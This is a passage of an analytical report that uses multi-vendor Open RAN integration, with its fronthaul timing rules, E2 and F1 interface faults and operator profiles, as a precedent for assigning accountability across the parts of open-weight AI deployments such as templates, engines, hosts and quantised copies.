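# Open RAN as a precedent for accountability in open-weight AI: what happens when parts come from many suppliers

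## What Open RAN and open-weight models are, and what accountability asks of each

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network, mainly antennas and base stations, that connects phones to the operator's core network. Open RAN is a RAN whose parts connect through published interfaces, so they can come from different suppliers. An operator that mixes suppliers has a multi-vendor RAN, which Open RAN permits but does not require. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, others can download and run, even if the developer has not published the training data or code.

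Open RAN and open-weight AI have little in common technically, but in both, one organisation assembles a working system from parts made by several others, which may never have dealt with one another. When the system fails, somebody has to work out which part failed and who must fix it. Mobile operators have struggled with this since about 2018. Commentators seldom apply the operators' experience to AI, and more often compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment. Comparisons between Open RAN and open-weight AI in this report are therefore inferences from how each is built, unless a source is named.

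### One supplier's box, divided

A conventional base station has a radio near the antenna and baseband equipment that does the digital processing. According to *Evaluating the Security of Open Radio Access Networks* (2022), one supplier commonly provides the hardware and software for both and defines the link between them. A rival's radio therefore cannot connect to the baseband equipment. The tutorial *Understanding O-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022) describes such equipment as a black box that operators cannot tune to local traffic, coordinate well with neighbouring equipment or easily mix with other suppliers' products.

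Operators hedge by buying from more than one supplier. The UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) noted in its *5G Supply Chain Diversification Strategy* (2020) that British operators typically buy from two, but use their equipment in different parts of the country. Each base station still comes entirely from one supplier.

This arrangement also partly settled who pays when things go wrong. DCMS found that operators had sought to pass the costs and risks of outages and poor performance to their suppliers, and only the big incumbents had the revenue to carry them. This is a barrier to new entrants, as DCMS noted, but it also meant that the buyer of a closed box had a supplier large enough to be held responsible for its failures.

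Open RAN splits the base station into three units. The radio unit, at the antenna, handles the radio-frequency signal and the last step of digital processing, which converts the signal's frequency components into the waveform that the antenna transmits. It does the reverse for incoming signals. The distributed unit does the rest of the signal processing, buffers data and schedules what goes out on the channel and when. These time-critical jobs stay together because they run in tight synchrony. The central unit handles less time-critical tasks, such as setting up and ending connections, managing quality of service, putting packets back in order and encrypting them.

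3GPP, the body that writes the main mobile standards, had proposed several ways to split functions between the radio unit and the distributed unit. A simpler radio unit is cheaper and easier to install, but the choice of split also determines how much data the link between the units must carry and how low its delay must be. Polese and colleagues describe the O-RAN Alliance's choice, "split 7.2x", as a balance between the simplicity of the radio unit and the demands on the link. The link at this split is called the open fronthaul.

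The fourth part, the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), has no equivalent in the old box. It is software that receives measurements from the network and sends back control decisions made by applications running on it. The near-real-time version works in loops of 10 milliseconds to one second and exchanges messages with the distributed and central units over the E2 interface. A slower version, with loops longer than a second, sets policy for the faster one. The applications can come from additional suppliers, and two of them may try to control the same function at once, so the architecture includes a mechanism to resolve conflicts.

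The distributed and central units can also run as software on ordinary servers, which brings in a server maker and perhaps a cloud platform, so a base station that used to come from one supplier can now involve half a dozen. *Interoperability Assessment of Fronthaul and E2 Interfaces for Multi-Vendor Open RAN Systems* (Mehran, Turyagyenda and Kaleshi, 2026) describes test systems that ran on Dell servers and switches, with the radio unit, distributed unit, central unit, controller and core network as separate components.

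### Who wanted this

Network operators started the move to Open RAN. In June 2016, AT&T, Deutsche Telekom, SK Telecom and the Stanford professor Sachin Katti founded the xRAN Forum to standardise critical elements of a software-based radio network. A second operator-led group, the C-RAN Alliance, aimed to pool baseband processing in data centres. In February 2018, AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange announced that the two groups would combine as the O-RAN Alliance. Twelve operators signed its constitution in Shanghai that June (NTT DOCOMO, *O-RAN Founding & Board Meeting Held*, 2018).

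The founders' announcement, Deutsche Telekom's *Industry Leaders Launch ORAN Alliance*, emphasizes openness, modularity, flexibility and lower cost. It does not mention bargaining power, unsurprisingly, since the operators still had to buy from the existing suppliers. It is still fair to infer that the operators wanted more of it. DCMS put the combined world market share of Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei above 80% and listed switching costs among the reasons operators returned to their existing suppliers. An operator that can replace one part at a time is in a stronger position in the next price negotiation.

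Governments took up Open RAN later and for a different reason. In July 2020 the UK government set a timetable to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, which by its own account left the country reliant on Nokia and Ericsson. DCMS called this "an intolerable resilience risk" and committed an initial £250 million to bringing in more suppliers, partly through Open RAN. *5G and Emerging Technology*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, added that the ban might give the two remaining suppliers too much business leverage, so by then ministers and operators shared some of the same worries.

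Open RAN began as a project of equipment buyers, and the Huawei bans later gave it public money and a political purpose. Some accounts merge the two motives. For example, a 2026 ORF Middle East commentary by Tara Kharat traces Open RAN's origins to a response to Chinese dominance of the equipment market. But the xRAN Forum was formed four years before Britain ordered the removal of Huawei equipment, and China Mobile was a founder of the Alliance.

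DCMS acknowledged that Open RAN would add "touch points" across the network that somebody had to secure, and would make system integration harder. Five years later, the UK government conceded in its *Government response to the Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Advisory Council report* (2025) that removing Huawei had made the market more concentrated and that many Open RAN deployments involved only a few suppliers; multi-vendor RAN remains rare.

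### The parts of a running open-weight system

A model's weights are files of numbers that do nothing on their own. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, use and modify, and notes that releasing the training data and code as well is uncommon. Licences vary a good deal. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a 2026 survey by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open "in some fashion". It gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, whose smaller version has a standard open-source licence while the larger one has commercial restrictions.

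Someone has to supply other parts before a model's weights can produce an answer. A chat template is the set of rules that turns a conversation into the exact text sequence the model was trained to read, including the markers that show where one speaker stops and the next begins. An inference engine loads the weights and produces the output. Because the engine is a separate product from the model, researchers can swap one engine for another to see what changes. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) reports such an experiment with five software set-ups. Four loaded numerically identical weights, but the fifth, Ollama, fetched a converted copy from its own registry, so even this controlled comparison included a second version of the weights.

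Such copies are common. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and money, and whoever does it can publish the result. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that the quantised model is a different artifact, with different numerical behaviour, but still circulates under the original model's name. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained for a particular task, that loads on top of the original ones. Both methods can produce a derivative model without the developer's involvement.

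Many users never handle the model's files. They rent the model from a host, a company that runs it on its own machines and sells access. Users of the largest models have little alternative. RedMonk gives the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters and thinks it very unlikely that anyone will run it locally. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studies this market, in which several hosts sell nominally the same model through different infrastructure. It cites earlier work on the possibility that a host has quantised, fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model it advertises.

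The last two parts are the tools and the deployer. Tools are outside programs, such as a search engine or a customer database, that the system calls when the model's output requests them. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and deals with the people it affects. In a hypothetical example, a housing association offers its tenants an advice assistant. The weights come from a laboratory in Hangzhou, the quantised copy from a volunteer, the engine from an open-source project, the adapter from a consultancy and the machines from a hosting company. The association supplies the documents that the assistant searches. The assistant then gives a tenant the wrong notice period.

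Open RAN's buyers organised to make their suppliers' products work together. With open-weight models, the initiative comes mostly from the suppliers, each for its own reasons. According to RedMonk, NVIDIA wants to sell hardware, IBM wants to sell consulting and software, and Alibaba wants to bring customers to its cloud. None of these aims requires common interfaces, though any of these companies might find them useful.

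### Open interfaces and open internals

"Open" means nearly opposite things in Open RAN and open-weight AI. Open RAN publishes the interfaces between parts but usually leaves the parts themselves closed. An open-weight release publishes the weights, which are the inside of one part, and often leaves its interfaces with the rest of the system loosely specified.

In telecoms, Mehran and colleagues give proprietary elements in suppliers' implementations as one reason the E2 interface is not yet mature. In AI, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a practitioner's account of getting small models to do coding work, defines a deployment by six things: the weight revision, the quantisation, the engine build, the template and parser, the context settings and the agent software on top. Its author came to assess the compatibility of "a deployment recipe, and not a model name".

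We can infer from the two designs that each kind of openness gives an investigator evidence that the other lacks. In an Open RAN, she can record the messages that cross an interface and check them against a published specification. If a message breaks the rules, she knows which unit sent it, but she must ask the supplier why. With an open-weight system, she can load the same weights herself and try to reproduce the failure, which no telecoms supplier would let her do with its source code. But if no agreed text specifies how an engine should treat those weights, reproducing the failure may not tell her who was at fault. She can also inspect every weight and still not know what the developer trained the model on.

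There are exceptions on both sides. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a body to look after OCUDU, an open-source implementation of the central and distributed units, but not the radio unit. The US government had paid two companies, DeepSig and Software Radio Systems, to write the initial software, and Ericsson and Nokia joined the body as founding members. Thomas Rondeau, who leads the work at the US Department of War, explained in RCR Wireless News' *Department of War takes aim at closed RAN stacks with open source* that he did not want every supplier "building their own version of O-RAN, carrying their own code around". The code is public, and the project has three years of government funding, after which it has to fund itself. Among AI models, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a release that includes data and training recipes along with the weights. Before that release,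 15 outside organisations checked whether the weights, including quantised copies, were ready to deploy.

### Four questions about accountability

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens to define accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the people harmed. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to the forum, which can question it, judge it and perhaps penalize it. This definition leaves open who the actor is, what it answers for, to whom, and in what circumstances.

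When a system is built from several suppliers' parts, an obligation to explain it does little good if nobody has the evidence needed to do so. Four questions help break down the problem, and they apply equally to a base station and to the housing association's assistant.

1. Did anyone assure the combination before use? Tests of each part separately do not settle this, because the fault may lie in how two sound parts fit together.
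2. Does anyone watch it in use? Suppliers update their parts on their own schedules, so a combination that worked in March may be a different one by June.
3. Can an investigator trace a fault to a part?
4. Does someone have to answer for it, by repairing the fault, explaining it or paying?

An accountability gap is a failure for which no one can show which party was responsible, or for which the responsible party has no duty or means to answer. The tenant with the wrong notice period could face either kind. There may be no record of which quantised copy the host was running that day, a problem better logs would help with. Even with perfect records, the volunteer may turn out to be responsible, having made no promises to anyone and having no money.

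The third question draws on what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands in her 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She wrote that when many people contribute to a mishap, "it may not be obvious who is to blame", because the most visible cause is often not where anyone made the decision. She found the problem at four levels, which Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, set out again in 2022. Inside a company, no single person makes all the decisions about a product. Separate groups build its modules, and it often includes other people's software. Finished systems depend on other systems, which may be unreliable or poorly matched. When hardware is involved, the fault may lie in the code, the machine or the interface between them.

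A conventional base station also had modules made by many people, and interfaces between its software and hardware. But most of those people worked for one company, which the operator could hold responsible and which could settle internally who was at fault. In Open RAN, the interfaces between modules are open and connect products from different companies. Open-weight AI also combines parts from different companies, and it adds a complication that Cooper and colleagues call recursive, because a model used as one component of a new system is already the work of many people. They also identify a dispute that better tracing would not settle, over how far a component's maker must state the limits of its proper use and how far its user must check that it suits the purpose.

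They call tracing an addressable technical challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* is slightly less optimistic, observing that the trail from a computer-related catastrophe "usually leads in many directions" because a single error is seldom the whole cause. The two views are compatible, since an investigator may trace every contribution and still have to divide the blame.

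Open RAN may have met the problem in practice. Kharat writes in her ORF Middle East commentary that every additional supplier brought more testing and "exposed accountability gaps". She gives no specific case, so her claim is only suggestive.

### Which roles correspond

The pairings in the table are inferences from what each party does, and some of them are loose.

| Open RAN role | Nearest role in an open-weight system | How well they match |
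|---|---|---|
| Operator, which runs the network and serves subscribers | Deployer | Well as to facing the public; less well as to control, since a deployer may run none of the parts itself |
| Suppliers of the radio, distributed and central units | Model developer and inference-engine maintainers | Partly; unit suppliers sell to a known customer, while a developer may not know who has downloaded the weights |
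| Supplier of servers and cloud platform | Host | Partly; a host may also choose the engine, precision and template |
| Supplier of the RAN intelligent controller | No counterpart | A deployer can add monitoring, but has no standard feed of measurements like E2 |
| Supplier of applications on the controller | Tool supplier | Weakly; the applications send decisions into the network, whereas tools carry out requests |
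| O-RAN Alliance, which writes interfaces and test specifications | No counterpart with the same remit | Developers, engine projects and hosts each set conventions |
| Neutral test laboratory, such as the UK's SONIC Labs | No settled counterpart | The outside checks on *Apertus 1.5* came close, for one release |
| Integrator, which makes the parts work as one system and answers for the result | Deployer or host, by default | Often nobody has agreed to take the role |
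| No counterpart | Maker of a quantised copy | Alters another party's part and passes it on under the old name |
| No counterpart | Maker of an adapter or other derivative model | Can change behaviour without the developer's knowledge |

The last two rows are empty on the left because Open RAN suppliers usually keep their code closed, so nobody can modify a supplier's distributed unit and redistribute it under the supplier's name. OCUDU may change that in time. Modifying and redistributing models this way is common with open weights, and Meinhardt and colleagues observe that no central source shows everywhere the models have gone.

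An operator can use its invoices to list its direct suppliers. The list will not include the makers of subcomponents, among whom the UK government warns of hidden concentrations, but it gives an investigator a starting point. The housing association has only one invoice, from the host, so it cannot identify its other suppliers this way.

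## Open RAN interfaces and why compliant equipment still fails to connect

Suppliers can all follow the published specifications and still deliver parts that don't work together. *Test Plans, Results, and Lessons Learned About Open RAN Integration* (Pinson, Poletti and colleagues, 2025) describes two contests in which US government engineers paired products from companies that had mostly never worked together. In 2023, all ten products passed when tested individually, but only four of the six teams passed the mandatory tests once their parts were connected.

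Often when equipment fails to connect, no supplier has broken a rule, so the operator does not know which one to call. The clearest example is the open fronthaul, the interface between the distributed unit and the radio unit, because its central rule is arithmetic.

### A deadline at the antenna

A 5G network divides time into slots and each slot into symbols, the shortest pieces of signal that it schedules. In a common configuration, a slot lasts half a millisecond and holds 14 symbols, so the radio unit has to start a new symbol about every 36 microseconds and cannot wait for data.

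According to *ProtO-RU* (Zhou, Khooi and colleagues, 2025), the distributed unit must first send a control message with the scheduling for one or more coming symbols, and the radio unit sets aside memory accordingly. The user-data packets follow, carrying samples of the signal itself. The radio unit unpacks the samples, converts them into a waveform and transmits it at the scheduled time.

The radio unit accepts packets only within a set window and discards the rest, because late packets miss this processing and early ones have to be stored in its limited memory. In an example from Intel's manual for its fronthaul circuit design (Intel, 2024), the window opens 103 microseconds before transmission and closes 98 microseconds before it. A packet that arrives 100 microseconds ahead is on time. The circuit drops packets that arrive 243 or 50 microseconds ahead, counting the first as early and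 the second as late.

All of this requires the two units' clocks to be synchronized. *Toward Next Generation Open Radio Access Network* (2021) gives the permitted error between them as plus or minus 1.5 microseconds.

### The two inequalities

The specification counts backward from the moment when the antenna transmits. It uses three quantities:

- T1a is how long before transmission the distributed unit sends a packet.
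- T2a is how long before transmission the radio unit receives it.
- T12 is how long the packet spends in the network between them.

Each quantity has a maximum and a minimum. Because the count runs backward, the maximum T1a is the earliest sending time and the minimum T1a is the latest. Mehran and colleagues, who connected products from different suppliers at SONIC Labs, a British laboratory with government funding, state the rule for downlink data (data on its way to the phone) as two inequalities:

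T1a(max) ≤ T2a(max) + T12(min)

T1a(min) ≥ T2a(min) + T12(max)

Under the first inequality, a packet that leaves at the first permitted moment and crosses the network as fast as possible must not arrive before the radio unit's window opens. Under the second, a packet that leaves at the last permitted moment and meets the longest delay must arrive before the window closes.

In the first of the three working profiles, the distributed unit sends user data packets between 345 and 294 microseconds before the radio unit is due to transmit them. The radio unit accepts packets that arrive between 375 and 134 microseconds before transmission, and the network may take from 0 to 160 microseconds to deliver them.

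A packet sent at 345 with no delay arrives at 345, 30 microseconds after the window opens. This satisfies the first inequality, since 345 is less than 375 + 0. A packet sent at 294 that spends 160 microseconds in the network arrives at 134, just as the window closes. This satisfies the second inequality exactly, since 294 = 134 + 160. If the network took one microsecond longer, the radio unit would discard that packet.

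Mehran and colleagues explain that a radio unit can open its window earlier if designers give it more memory and processing, but it cannot close the window later because it needs a minimum time to turn samples into a waveform.

Control messages have their own windows, which must be earlier than those for user data. In the first profile the lead is 125 microseconds, so the distributed unit can start sending control messages at 470 microseconds and the radio unit can start receiving them at 500 microseconds. If a control message is lost, the user data that depends on it may be lost too. For example, Zhou and colleagues' radio unit discards any user data that has no matching control entry.

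### Two working systems that cannot exchange parts

Adding the two inequalities shows that the receiving window must be at least as long as the sending window plus the variation in network delay. ETSI, the European standards body that republishes the fronthaul specification, expresses the same limit as the maximum delay variation a pair can tolerate, which is the receiving window minus the sending window.

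SONIC Labs' first two profiles both pass this test in their own systems.

| User data, in microseconds | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Length of sending window | 51 | 80 |
| Longest network delay | 160 | 40 |
| Length of receiving window needed | 211 | 120 at most |
| Length of receiving window provided | 241 | 140 |

If an operator installed the second system's radio unit on the first system's network, some packets would miss the unit's receiving window. Mehran and colleagues did not test this combination, so this conclusion is calculated from their figures. Delay on the first network can vary by 160 microseconds, but the radio unit's window is only 140 microseconds long. Even if the distributed unit could send every packet at the same instant, the fastest and slowest would arrive 160 microseconds apart, so no change to its settings could fix the problem. With the first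 system's actual sending window of 51 microseconds, the radio unit could tolerate only 89 microseconds of variation.

Each party in this example has met its specification. The radio unit accepts packets when its supplier said it would, the distributed unit sends them when it should, and the network stays within its stated delay. The failure comes from combining parts whose timings are incompatible, and only whoever chose the combination could have prevented it, by comparing the figures.

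The mismatch might also take a while to show. Delay is nearly constant on a short, lightly used fibre, so the mismatched pair could run well in a laboratory and begin to lose packets only on a longer or busier link. ETSI's text requires the receiving unit to count packets that arrive on time, too early and too late, which would at least reveal the loss. But it leaves the response to each implementation and puts alarms and fault handling outside its scope. A count of late packets alone also cannot show whether the distributed unit sent them late or the network delayed them.

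The radio unit built by Zhou and colleagues is a more extreme case. It runs in software on ordinary processors and is far slower than a commercial product. It needs user data between 2,454 and 2,015 microseconds before transmission. The distributed unit in SONIC Labs' first profile sends nothing earlier than 345 microseconds before transmission, so every packet would miss the deadline by at least 1,670 microseconds. Yet the slow radio unit ran stably with two different open-source implementations of the other units, because the researchers could change the settings to make those units schedule and send data much further ahead. Compatibility can therefore depend more on whether a supplier lets the integrator adjust a setting than on the setting's original value.

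Their published settings do not quite satisfy the rule, either. They allow the distributed unit to send 2,460 microseconds ahead over a one-metre cable with almost no delay, so messages could arrive about 6 microseconds before the radio unit's window opens. Perhaps the distributed unit seldom sent anything that early. Similarly, SONIC Labs' third profile passed on a network with ideal transport, even though it gave control messages no lead over user data and did not fully follow the specification's timing model. Compliance by both parts and a successful connection are therefore each weak evidence of the other.

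### Copying the settings across

The distributed unit needs the radio unit's timing figures. The specification allows engineers to enter them in advance or the equipment to measure the delay. At SONIC Labs, the engineers entered them in advance from the radio unit's delay profile, without using the management interface.

Timing is a small part of what the two suppliers must agree on. *Open RAN Handbook* (Dumbre and Koo, 2023), written for the operator Vodafone and the test-equipment maker Keysight, includes questionnaires for suppliers to complete before a test. The one for the distributed unit has well over a hundred items. The two units must match on the speed of the Ethernet link, the method of compressing samples, the number of bits in each sample, the method of steering radio beams, and the category of radio unit. The category determines which unit does part of the signal processing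 for multiple antennas.

It is easy to get one of these wrong by hand. Even the handbook appears to swap the radio unit's limits for control messages and user data in its table for deriving the distributed unit's downlink timing. With the figures from SONIC Labs' first profile, an engineer who followed the table would let the distributed unit send user data about 499 microseconds ahead, but the radio unit discards any that arrives more than 375 microseconds ahead.

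### Faults behind a successful connection

The E2 interface links the distributed and central units to the near-real-time controller. Its messages are less urgent than the fronthaul's, and their content causes faults more often than their timing does. Mehran and colleagues describe one integration in enough detail to follow the faults in order. They first presented this work at a conference in October 2025, so newer products may behave better.

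An E2 connection begins when a unit sends its identity and basic configuration to the controller in a setup request. The first requests at SONIC Labs failed because the controller could not decode them. The software in the distributed and central units followed version 1 of the performance measurement specification, dated February 2020. The controller came from another supplier and followed version 2.02, dated July 2022. The O-RAN Alliance had not made the later version backward compatible. To solve the problem, the units needed new software that supported version 2.03, and the controller needed a new monitoring application.

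After that the setup procedure succeeded, but the units reported the wrong cell identity, the number the controller uses to identify which cell a measurement describes. The engineers had to search for the cause inside the setup request, where the specification nests fields within other fields. The units' software was sending a hard-coded identity (one fixed in its code) instead of reading the real one from the running network, so the software had to change again.

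The controller could now send a subscription request for measurements. The units could not process the request correctly because it contained the identity of a nonexistent cell, ffffffff0, instead of the real one, 000d41f70. The monitoring application had used a hard-coded identity instead of the one it received during setup. The value looks like a placeholder that a programmer forgot to replace, though Mehran and colleagues do not say so. Upgrading the controller's software fixed the problem.

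They also give an example from the setup procedure. The controller decoded the request correctly but replied with hard-coded identities for the base station and its distributed unit instead of those of the equipment that had just connected.

A successful setup hid these faults for two reasons. First, some faults could not appear until earlier ones were fixed. Nobody could see that a value inside a setup request was wrong while the controller could not decode the request, and the subscription fault could not appear until there was a connection to subscribe over. Second, decoding a message tests only its form. A wrong cell identity has the same length and sits in the same field as a right one, so the software accepts it. To catch the error, someone has to open the message and compare the value with the actual cell. Mehran and colleagues similarly conclude that passing one interoperability test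 case does not establish that two products work together, and that engineers also need to check the data inside the messages.

Some of these faults are easier to assign to a supplier than others. A supplier that hard-codes a cell identity has made a mistake, and the recorded message shows which supplier made it. Here both suppliers had made the same kind of mistake, so each could have pointed to a real defect in the other's product. The version mismatch is harder to assign because each product followed a version that the Alliance had published. Whether the older product was out of date or the newer one premature depends on what the buyer ordered.

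### What a specification leaves open

The US Institute for Telecommunication Sciences (ITS), the federal laboratory that helped run the contests, had problems similar to those at SONIC Labs. *Lessons Learned from ITS Open RAN System Integration* (2025) describes how the Institute bought three Open RAN systems on the open market, two from one vendor and one from another, and installed them in its laboratory. All the equipment met the specifications of 3GPP and the O-RAN Alliance, but the engineers still ran into misconfigured timers, differences in how products handled messages, incompatible bit rates and mismatched versions of the standards.

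To resolve these faults, they held many debugging sessions with both vendors, the makers of the core network and test equipment, and their own networking staff. The Institute lists the faults without saying which products each one lay between. Since there were only two RAN vendors, some faults may have arisen between a RAN and the core network or test equipment. Those would be weaker evidence against mixing radio and distributed units, but they would still show that compliant products can fail to work together.

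The Institute attributes such failures to the options that both sets of specifications give vendors in configuring their equipment. A specification makes some features mandatory and others optional, and it permits a range of values for many settings. Two suppliers can both comply by providing every mandatory feature, yet choose different permitted options and values. Their products can fail to connect when one depends on a choice the other did not make.

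According to the O-RAN Software Community's *Transport Layer and O-RAN Fronthaul Protocol Implementation*, the community's open-source fronthaul code supports pre-configured transport delays, which are mandatory, but not the method in which the equipment measures the delay. An operator whose plans rely on measurement could not use this code, but would have no grounds to call it non-compliant for that reason.

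Choices like this multiply quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no options allow 1,024 configurations of one product and more than a million pairings of two such products. Pinson and colleagues report that the specifications offer hundreds of parameters, because operators have different needs. Suppliers favour certain combinations, so far fewer occur in practice. Even so, Dumbre and Koo conclude that no supplier can build, test and optimise its product for every possible partner, although a few pages earlier the same handbook says operators can choose the best supplier for each part, "safe in the knowledge that components will work together".

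Version differences add to the problem, as the E2 case showed, and the specifications change often. ETSI published version 12 of the fronthaul specification in April 2024. A North American guide for suppliers, published on February 10, 2025, refers to version 16.01. Mehran and colleagues cite version 17.01, also dated February 2025. Two products designed a year apart may well follow different versions, though not every new version breaks compatibility with the last.

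Pinson and colleagues found that mismatches between contestants' products mostly came from different release versions, optional features or differing interpretations of the same requirement. Contestants made much faster progress once they stopped blaming one another's products and began to work together, which makes sense if many of the faults were not one supplier's sole responsibility. Some contestants could not easily look for the cause even in their own products, because these contained third-party modules that they could not examine or change.

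### Full compliance at a third of the speed

F1, the interface between the central unit and the distributed unit, provides some of the clearest evidence that a specification can leave no one responsible for a fault. According to Pinson and colleagues, many suppliers either do not expose F1 or do not follow its standard. Partly for that reason, the organisers of the 2023 contest accepted the two units as a single product.

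*Enabling and Validating F1 Interoperability Between Open-Source 5G RAN Stacks* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, reports an attempt to connect the central unit of one open-source project to the distributed unit of another, using the US-funded OCUDU and the older OpenAirInterface. Both needed changes before they would work together. The thesis compares ten set-ups, some mixed and some from a single project, over a real radio link. With compatible settings on each side, the mixed systems were as fast as the unmixed ones.

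In one mixed configuration, however, download speed fell to roughly 30% of what the radio link could carry. The two products had connected, and both remained fully compliant with the 3GPP and O-RAN requirements. Neither the 3GPP specifications nor the Alliance's interoperability tests for this interface rule out such a loss, so an operator in this position could not show either supplier a requirement it had broken.

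The thesis proposes five changes, two to the 3GPP specifications and three to the Alliance's. Together, they would define the missing requirements and make them a condition of the Alliance's certification badges. The thesis compared the two sets of source code directly, which would not have been possible with closed products.

### Choosing for everyone

The usual remedy is a profile, a document that selects one set of the options and values the specifications permit. ATIS (2025), a North American standards body, attributes poor interoperability to multiple interpretations, varying configurations and numerous optional features. Its profile sets a common minimum for suppliers, but covers only outdoor cells on standalone 5G networks. The O-RAN Alliance collects profiles for fronthaul testing, and Vodafone wanted operators to agree on a few "deployment blueprints" so that suppliers could concentrate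 on those.

A profile would have prevented some of the failures above. If the buyer had required one version of the measurement specification, the first E2 fault would not have occurred, and a common timing profile would have ruled out the mismatched radio unit. A profile would not have stopped a programmer from hard-coding a cell identity, and it could have addressed the F1 slowdown only after someone had discovered the problem and worked out which settings to require.

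Someone with authority over the suppliers also has to write each profile, and the Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO thinks this should be the operator. Its *Best Practices and Lessons Learned from Open and Intelligent RAN Commercial Deployment* (2025) reports that discrepancies in interpretation and incompatible optional features "occur frequently", even after years of running equipment from several suppliers. DOCOMO gives every supplier a profile of the features and parameters to use, and has the suppliers exchange and check their data models on paper before anyone connects the equipment. It credits this coordination for its ability to launch a nationwide Open RAN network from the first day of its 5G service. It also concedes that some operators lack the skill to write such a profile, and recommends that they find an experienced partner or use a framework such as OREX, its own initiative for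 sharing integration know-how.

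## Open-weight model interfaces and how the same weights come to behave differently

DOCOMO can write a profile because the telecoms specifications list the options it can choose from, but much of an open-weight system has no such list. Published standards cover how an application addresses a host, how developers store weights and how a system connects to its tools. Between those points, each developer and engine project follows its own conventions, so the same weights can behave very differently in different set-ups.

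### From a message to a tool call

Suppose a tenant asks the housing association's assistant how much notice she must give, and the system has to look up her tenancy in a database. Her question goes through six steps.

1. The association's application sends the host a list of messages. Each message has a role, such as user or assistant, and the application attaches descriptions of the tools that the model may call.
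2. The chat template turns the list into one continuous text, which also sets out the tools and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.
3. The tokeniser splits this text into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that the model works with.
4. The inference engine uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Sampling settings govern the choice. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, for example, and a repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less common.
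5. The output parser looks for a tool call in the result. At this stage a call is only text, in a layout that the developer chose for training. The parser extracts the tool's name and arguments and converts them to a format that the application can read.
6. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the message list and sends the whole list back to the host.

Because of the last step, a mistake in one round becomes part of the input to the next.

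| Part of the chain | Usual supplier | Specification shared across suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Message list | Deployer's application | OpenAI's formats, which other companies imitate; Open Responses, where a host adopts it |
| Chat template | Model developer | None; each model has its own |
| Tokeniser | Model developer | None; vocabularies differ between model families |
| Weights | Model developer, or the maker of a quantised copy | Safetensors, for the file format |
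| Calculation and sampling | Engine project, with the host's settings | None for the numerical result |
| Output parser | Engine project, often with a separate parser for each model | None; the developer may document the layout |
| Tool call | Deployer or tool supplier | Model Context Protocol, where the tool supports it |

If the association rents the model, the host runs everything from the template to the parser, and the association sees only the inputs and outputs.

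### Standards at the two ends

For a long time, the closest thing to a standard for the message list was OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which other companies copied. In December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it a "not-quite-specification" with dozens of slightly incompatible versions, and asked for a written specification and a test suite.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found uneven support for interface formats in the last quarter of 2025. Of 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 supported an OpenAI-style interface for a given model, and only 3.6 supported Anthropic's rival format. Error reporting was worse, with some hosts answering a failed request with the code for success and an empty reply. In other cases, a host's server failed but returned the code for a bad client request, which would send an investigator to the wrong party.

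Open Responses now offers something close to what Willison wanted. Its *Specification* builds on Responses, a newer OpenAI format, and separates what an implementation must do from what it should or may do. *Multi-Provider Inference API*, a March 2026 proposal to the internet standards body IETF, had already described OpenAI's format as a de facto standard. Angie Jones, in *What Open Responses changes for AI developers*, explains that developers have had to maintain a separate adapter for each provider because each describes tools and returns results in its own way.

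OpenAI has given up sole control of Open Responses. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), part of the Linux Foundation, announced that OpenAI had contributed the project to it. Under the Open Responses *Technical Charter* (2026), a committee initially made up of the project's maintainers oversees the technical work.

The same foundation hosts the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI systems to connect to outside tools and data, which Anthropic donated in December 2025. The foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, but according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, the existing maintainers still make the decisions about the protocol.

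Safetensors, a common format for weight files, joined the PyTorch Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, in April 2026. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the company designed the format because older weight files could run malicious code on the machine that opened them. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) notes that the PyTorch Foundation also hosts vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine.

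One parent organisation thus houses a message format, a tool protocol, a weight format and a major engine. This slightly resembles the O-RAN Alliance, but the projects are separate and none is responsible for the whole chain. Open Responses describes what passes between the application and the host, while the template and the parser operate on the host's side. Its test suite checks replies against the schema, which defines their form. A model that answers in plain text when it should have called a tool can still return a well-formed reply.

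### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test in which this happened about a thousand times. An engineer ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, on vLLM and tested it with a benchmark of about 4,000 requests. Moonshot publishes the benchmark because, as it admits in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, the model performs inconsistently across hosts. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid, while the first run on vLLM made 218 valid calls.

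Only 30 of the calls on vLLM were invalid. The rest of the shortfall came from requests where the model replied in plain text without attempting a call.

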